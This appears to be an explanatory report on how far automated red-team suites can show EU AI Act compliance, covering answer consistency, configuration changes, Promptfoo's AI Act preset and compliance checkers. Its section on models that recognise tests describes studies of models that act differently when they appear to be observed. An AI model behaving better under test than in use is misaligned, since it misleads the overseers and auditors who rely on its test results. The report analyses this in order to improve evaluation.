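*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a photograph. It did not measure safety. Each question had four versions, and each of 18 models answered every version six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to get all four versions right four times each, the average fell to 86%.

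If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Even so, models with similar scores on a single try can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The test used questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so these rates probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

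A safety suite can hide the same kind of gap. The gap matters most for duties that allow almost no failures, such as answering truthfully when a customer asks whether the chatbot is human.

To find such failures, testers need to repeat each request and vary its wording. For the 12 best models, when a group of four versions of a question included a failure, usually only one version failed. A suite that picked one version at random would miss such a failure three times out of four. Repetition also matters because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

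With 16 attempts per request, the Munich company's 500 attempts would cover only 31 requests. It could instead run a broad test with one attempt per request and repeat only the requests where a failure would do the most harm.

### Models that recognise a test

The internal activity of some models differs between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier picked out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. This result doesn't show that the models behave differently when tested.

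The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that wrote that they were being tested refused more often and got better safety scores. This could be a coincidence, since the most obviously harmful requests may also look most like tests. The paper also cites stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, from experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its willingness to comply with harmful requests.

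However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complied when it appeared to be observed and when it did not. The paper also cites research that found little effect when models said they recognised a test. The problem seems to vary greatly between models, so a provider has to check its own.

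Suppose the Paris company's model fails on 1% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and on 10% when it does not. If it recognises 90% of the suite's inputs as tests, its measured failure rate is 1.9%. If only 5% of real harmful requests look like tests, its failure rate in use is about 9.6%. More attempts would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise.

One remedy is to make tests look like real use, for example by basing them on customers' conversations with personal data removed. Testers can also compare replies that mention a test with those that do not, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which only one of 15 correlations between measures of recognition was statistically significant. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a good result on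 the others.

Developers also try to keep a model from recognizing a test by altering its internal activity during the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that this can reduce how often the model mentions tests without changing the part of that recognition that matters for safety. For now, the best check is to compare test results with failures found when the model is in use.

### When the product differs from the one tested

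Changing a product's settings can multiply its failure rate. One part of Gupta's experiment compared standing instructions. With tools and neutral instructions, Google's Gemma 3 took a forbidden action on 25% of the requests it refused in chat. Adding safety reminders cut this to 3%. For a Mistral model, instructions that encouraged tool use raised the rate from 25% to 49%. This is another reason for the Munich company to test the riskiest settings that the travel agency can choose.

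Settings that save money can also affect test results. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. This test again used ordinary questions, but a company that tests a chatbot at a high reasoning setting and sells it at a low one has tested a different configuration from the one it sells.

The product can also change after the test. During Kelly's study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that built on the older model could have been switched to the newer one without changing its own software. Retraining can also change a model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can make a model less safe and its evaluation results less consistent. Even if the model stays the same, a product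 can get worse when the documents it uses change, as happened with the credit chatbot described earlier.

A company needs to keep the model version fixed and repeat the test after every known change. It also needs to test the live product regularly, because it may not hear about every change. If the Munich chatbot's failure rate rose to 1%, a weekly run of 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of detecting a failure within three weeks, provided that the judge recognised it.

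Such a run still uses the company's own questions. Real conversations can reveal failures that nobody thought to test, but when failures are rare, most flagged conversations are false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a reviewer would have to read 13 or 14 flagged conversations, on average, to find each real failure.

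## Which legal requirements can automated probes not reach?

Suppose the Paris company had a perfect red-team suite that tried every message a user could send and had a judge that was never wrong. Leaked questions, weak judges and other measurement errors would no longer matter, and the company would know exactly how often its model fails.

Passing a red-team test suite cannot establish that a provider complies with the AI Act, because the suite tests how a product responds to inputs, while many of the Act's duties concern who can access a server, what staff do after an accident, or whether a risk is worth taking.

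### What a perfect suite would leave open

The table sorts the main duties by how much evidence a perfect test suite could provide. A test result counts as evidence only if it would help an auditor decide whether the company has met the duty.

| Duty | What a probe can do | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing that a system is AI (Article 50) | A probe can measure it | The notice and the replies are visible to anyone who uses the product |
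| Marking synthetic content (Article 50) | A probe can measure it | Testers can count how many marks a detector finds |
| Adversarial testing (Article 55) | A probe gives part of the evidence | The provider must also document the work and use state-of-the-art methods |
| Risk estimation (Article 55) | A probe gives part of the evidence | It can show how often attacks succeed, but not how many attackers there are or what damage they would do |
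| Human oversight (Article 14) | A probe gives part of the evidence | Software can check that a stop control works, but not that people know when to use it |
| Incident reporting (Articles 55 and 73) | Only records or organisation can show it | The duty begins with an event outside the test |
| Protection of model weights (Article 55) | Only records or organisation can show it | It depends on the security of servers, buildings and staff accounts |
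| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Only records or organisation can show it | The policy governs how the company collects and uses data |
| Training-content summary (Article 53) | Only records or organisation can show it | Only the company's data records can confirm that the summary is true |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Only records or organisation can show it | The company must collect and analyse data from real use |
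| AI literacy (Article 4) | Only records or organisation can show it | The duty concerns what staff learn |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | It needs a legal or ethical judgement | Somebody has to decide whether an effect on people is justified |
| Accepting the remaining risk (Article 9 and the General-Purpose AI Code) | It needs a legal or ethical judgement | A measured risk is not acceptable or unacceptable in itself |
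| Ban on social scoring (Article 5) | It needs a legal or ethical judgement | The ban depends on where the data came from and how people are treated |

Some of these placements are debatable, including that of post-market monitoring, since many companies run their test suites on live products and could use the results as monitoring data. But a product's quality doesn't show whether, or how well, the company monitors it. The auditor needs to see the monitoring plan, the problems users reported and what staff did about them.

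Incident reporting is a clearer example of a requirement that automated probes cannot reach. If criminals use the Paris company's model to disable a hospital's computers and patients come to harm, the company must report what it knows to the AI Office without undue delay. The auditor has to find out when the company learned of the attack and when it sent the report. The auditor can also help test the process by sending a fictitious complaint to the company's public address and timing how long the complaint takes to reach the person responsible.

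A thief who wanted the model's weights would probably attack a server or an employee's account. Security specialists can test those routes by attacking the company's network, but a suite of prompts would tell them little about it. A publisher could also check part of a copyright policy without using the model, by putting up a web page with a machine-readable refusal and watching whether the company's crawler (the program that collects pages) copies it anyway.

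Human oversight depends partly on software, and the Vienna firm can automatically check that a recruiter can overrule its assistant's score and that doing so changes the shortlist. Article 14 also requires the firm to help recruiters understand the assistant's limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. To test this, the firm could hide 50 plainly wrong scores among 1,000 ordinary ones and ask recruiters to review them all. If they correct only 15 of the 50, oversight is poor even though the override works every time.

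A fundamental rights assessment requires judgement even when the facts are certain. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the city of Graz, as a public body, would have to assess the effect on people's rights before using the assistant to hire staff. Most private employers have no such duty. Suppose a perfect test shows that applicants who spent three years caring for a relative score five points lower than otherwise identical applicants. The city still has to decide whether recent experience matters enough for the job to justify the difference.

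The Omnibus instructs the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for these assessments, including through an automated tool. It also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A questionnaire can ensure that the city considers every question, but the city has to answer them itself.

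### Why "appropriate" is not a pass mark

A probe can measure how well a company marks its content, but the company also needs to know how good the result has to be. The Act usually sets that standard with a word such as "appropriate", which has no fixed numerical value.

Whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate" depends on what people use the system for. An assistant that invents a detail in 2% of its replies may be good enough for suggesting restaurants but not for summarising job applications, so a single limit would be too strict for one use or too lenient for the other. A standard could set a separate limit for each use, but its drafters would first have to decide how much harm each kind of error does.

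Article 9 requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system is "judged to be acceptable", and signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code are expected to make a similar decision about systemic risk. This is a judgement about who should bear the risk. In the earlier example, the Paris company expected its model to cause one extra successful attack on a power grid every ten years. Better tests could make that estimate more precise, but they could not settle whether people should accept the extra blackouts so that others can use the model. Many of the people who would suffer the blackouts are not the company's customers, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

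Whether a company's marking meets Article 50(2) depends partly on what other companies can do, because the Act requires marking to work only "as far as this is technically feasible" and takes account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Suppose the Paris company's detector finds the watermark in 95% of cropped images. That may be enough in December 2026 if no affordable method does better, but it could fall short by 2028 if a competitor has released a free method that finds 99%. Testing the company's own detector would not reveal the change.

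Lawmakers sometimes turn a vague standard into a number. Many countries set a blood alcohol limit for drivers, so the police do not have to argue about who was fit to drive. The limit works because everyone can measure blood alcohol in the same way, but setting it still requires a judgement about how much danger to allow. Marking could plausibly get a similar limit once testers agree on a set of files and alterations. A limit for jailbreaks would be harder to maintain, because attackers change their methods when defences improve.

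### Promptfoo's AI Act preset

Commercial suites already map their tests to articles of the Act. Promptfoo's AI Act preset lets a tester run 14 groups of tests with one line in a configuration file. Six groups are named after practices under Article 5, and eight after high-risk areas in Annex III.

The preset could influence many companies' compliance files. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, so an auditor who receives Promptfoo results for an OpenAI model should note the connection.

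Each group combines a few of the suite's general-purpose plugins, and the plugins often have little to do with the legal label.

| Label in the preset | What the tests look for | What the law is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring | False information, and failure to correct a user's mistakes | Unfair treatment of people because of a score |
| Biometric categorisation | Leaks of personal data and other privacy failures | Inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data |
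| Real-time biometric identification | The same leaks and privacy failures | Live identification of people in public places for law enforcement |
| Employment | Impersonation, leaks of personal data, and failure to correct a user's mistakes | All the high-risk requirements for systems that recruit or manage workers |

The groups for biometric categorisation, real-time identification and the biometric area of Annex III contain the same three plugins. Promptfoo notes that testers using the Annex III group have to describe the biometric behaviour they want to test. Without such descriptions, a report could show passes under three legal headings for a single test that doesn't involve a face or a camera.

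The preset also names only five of Article 5's ten bans, a total that includes the two the Omnibus added. The omissions include emotion recognition at work, crime prediction based on profiling, and the mass collection of facial images. The preset's sixth group under Article 5 covers identifying people in recorded footage, which the Act generally treats as high-risk but does not ban outright.

The employment group does not compare how a system treats men and women, so it would miss the main danger of the Vienna firm's assistant. Promptfoo describes the preset as "complete EU AI Act compliance testing", but it also lists duties that go beyond testing. These include telling users about AI and marking content, the two duties in the first table that a probe can measure best.

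The individual tests can still be useful. A chatbot that leaks personal data is a problem under data protection law, whatever heading the report lists the test under. Promptfoo also tells its users that compliance requires documentation, human oversight and incident reporting. An auditor who receives a report based on the preset should first read the test inputs, ignoring the legal labels, and then decide which duty, if any, they concern.

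### A model that gives a score and a company that runs a scoring system

The tests in the social-scoring group have little to do with social scoring. One of its two plugins looks for misinformation, and the other checks whether a model corrects a user's false assumptions. Promptfoo's *Overreliance Plugin* gives the example of a request to plan a ski trip to Argentina in December, when it is summer there. The Munich company's travel chatbot could therefore fail a social-scoring test if it answered such a request by recommending a ski hotel.

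Testers can write a more relevant probe. Sauter's *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance* gives a sample policy under which the model's output must not include a social score of the user. Suppose the Munich company adopts this policy, and a tester persuades the chatbot to rate a customer's trustworthiness as 3 out of 10. The chatbot has failed the probe, but the company has probably not broken the ban on social scoring.

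The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into three conditions, all of which must be true:

- Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system's purpose or use is to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
- The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment in an unrelated social context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

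The chatbot's rating comes from a single conversation, and nobody treats the customer worse because of it.

Suppose a software firm builds a fraud-detection system on the Paris company's model and sells it to a welfare agency. The system estimates how likely each recipient of a household allowance is to commit fraud, partly from their social media activity and their spouse's nationality. The agency investigates people with high scores. The Commission gives a very similar system as an example of a banned practice.

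A red-team run on the model might find nothing wrong. The firm could use the model only to summarise social media posts and use ordinary software to calculate the scores, so the model would never receive a request for a social score. Even tests of the whole product would show only the scores, not what the agency does with them.

A similar score can be legal elsewhere. For example, a bank may assess a customer's creditworthiness from relevant financial data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, although the system is then normally high-risk. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to find out where the data came from, which laws allow its use and what happens to people with bad scores. Having an official make the final decision does not automatically exempt the system from the ban, because the score only has to play a sufficiently important role in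 that decision.

According to Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, the suite's usual judge is a language model that checks whether each output fits the application's intended behaviour. Its verdicts do not settle these questions either, because a rating of a citizen could pass if the company describes its product as a tool for rating citizens.

Sauter's probe can still help the Munich company. The Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable banned uses, where feasible and proportionate. A high refusal rate is evidence that one of those measures works. The company should also exclude banned practices in its terms of use and tell the travel agency about the limits.

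Companies have few precedents to guide them in borderline cases. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under it when it published its analysis. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also stresses in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

### Compliance checkers are mostly questionnaires

A company that does not know which duties apply to it may use an online compliance checker. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 of these tools in September 2025 and selected 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act.

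Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chat assistants and two are technical tools. One technical tool compares a model's documentation with a checklist based on the Act. The other, the benchmark suite COMPL-AI, is the only one of the 12 that tests how a model behaves, and it has no usable measurements for many of its own requirements.

The researchers checked the tools' questions and results for 18 of the Act's articles. Ten tools covered the bans in Article 5 and the classification of high-risk systems in Article 6, and nine covered Article 50. Only four or five tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. Three covered the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27. This pattern makes sense, because a few questions can easily establish whether a system screens job applicants, but not whether its data is good or its logs are complete.

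The team also entered six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, into each of the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedging word such as "may". Some caution is justified because the law depends on facts that a short form does not collect, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not give the user an instruction.

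Tao and colleagues do not report how often the tools agreed with a legal analysis. They did not establish a correct legal answer for every result, because the answer depends on detailed facts and exceptions. Ten tools cover Article 5, but the study does not show that they all apply it correctly.

One questionnaire wrongly treated every use of real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only law enforcement use in public places. A chat assistant running on GPT-4o classified a system as banned, but when the assistant ran on GPT-5, it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chat assistant corrected a wrong answer after the user objected, so a user might also be able to talk such an assistant out of a correct answer.

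None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and could create a "false sense of compliance". Some may have improved since 2025, but a questionnaire still depends on what the company says about itself. A red-team suite tests the product directly, but someone must first choose the right legal duty. A company can sensibly use a questionnaire to draft a list of duties and a suite to test compliance with a few of them, as long as someone who knows the law reviews the list.

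### The case for automated suites

Automated testing can't check many of the duties, but it is still worthwhile for most companies, mainly because it is cheap. A person who needs three minutes to write a hostile message and read the reply would take 25 hours to make 500 attempts. A suite can run them overnight, and several of the best-known suites are free. Without automation, a company the size of the Munich one may do very little testing.

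Hostile inputs also find problems that ordinary quality checks miss, which is why OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents them as a complement to those checks. When a probe exposes a failure and a person confirms it, the result strongly supports the simple claim that this version of the product gave this harmful reply to this input.

Because test suites are repeatable, outsiders can use them too. A national authority with three technical employees could ask 50 customer-service chatbots whether they are human, in the same words and languages, and then look closely at those that answer yes. The results would help justify which products it examines first, but the authority would still have to investigate before it fined anyone.

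Suites are most valuable for catching regressions, failures that appear or return after a change. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for developers of AI agents, recommends keeping every successful attack as a permanent test. The Munich company, for example, would keep the wording that once revealed a traveller's booking. If a new version of the chatbot fails more often than the old one on the same inputs, the company can delay the release without first deciding what level of security is "appropriate".

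A mediocre judge also distorts the comparison less than it distorts an absolute failure rate, provided that it makes similar mistakes on both versions. Small regressions can still go unnoticed. With 500 independent attempts on each version and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% about 96% of the time, but a rise from 1% to 2% only about 25% of the time.
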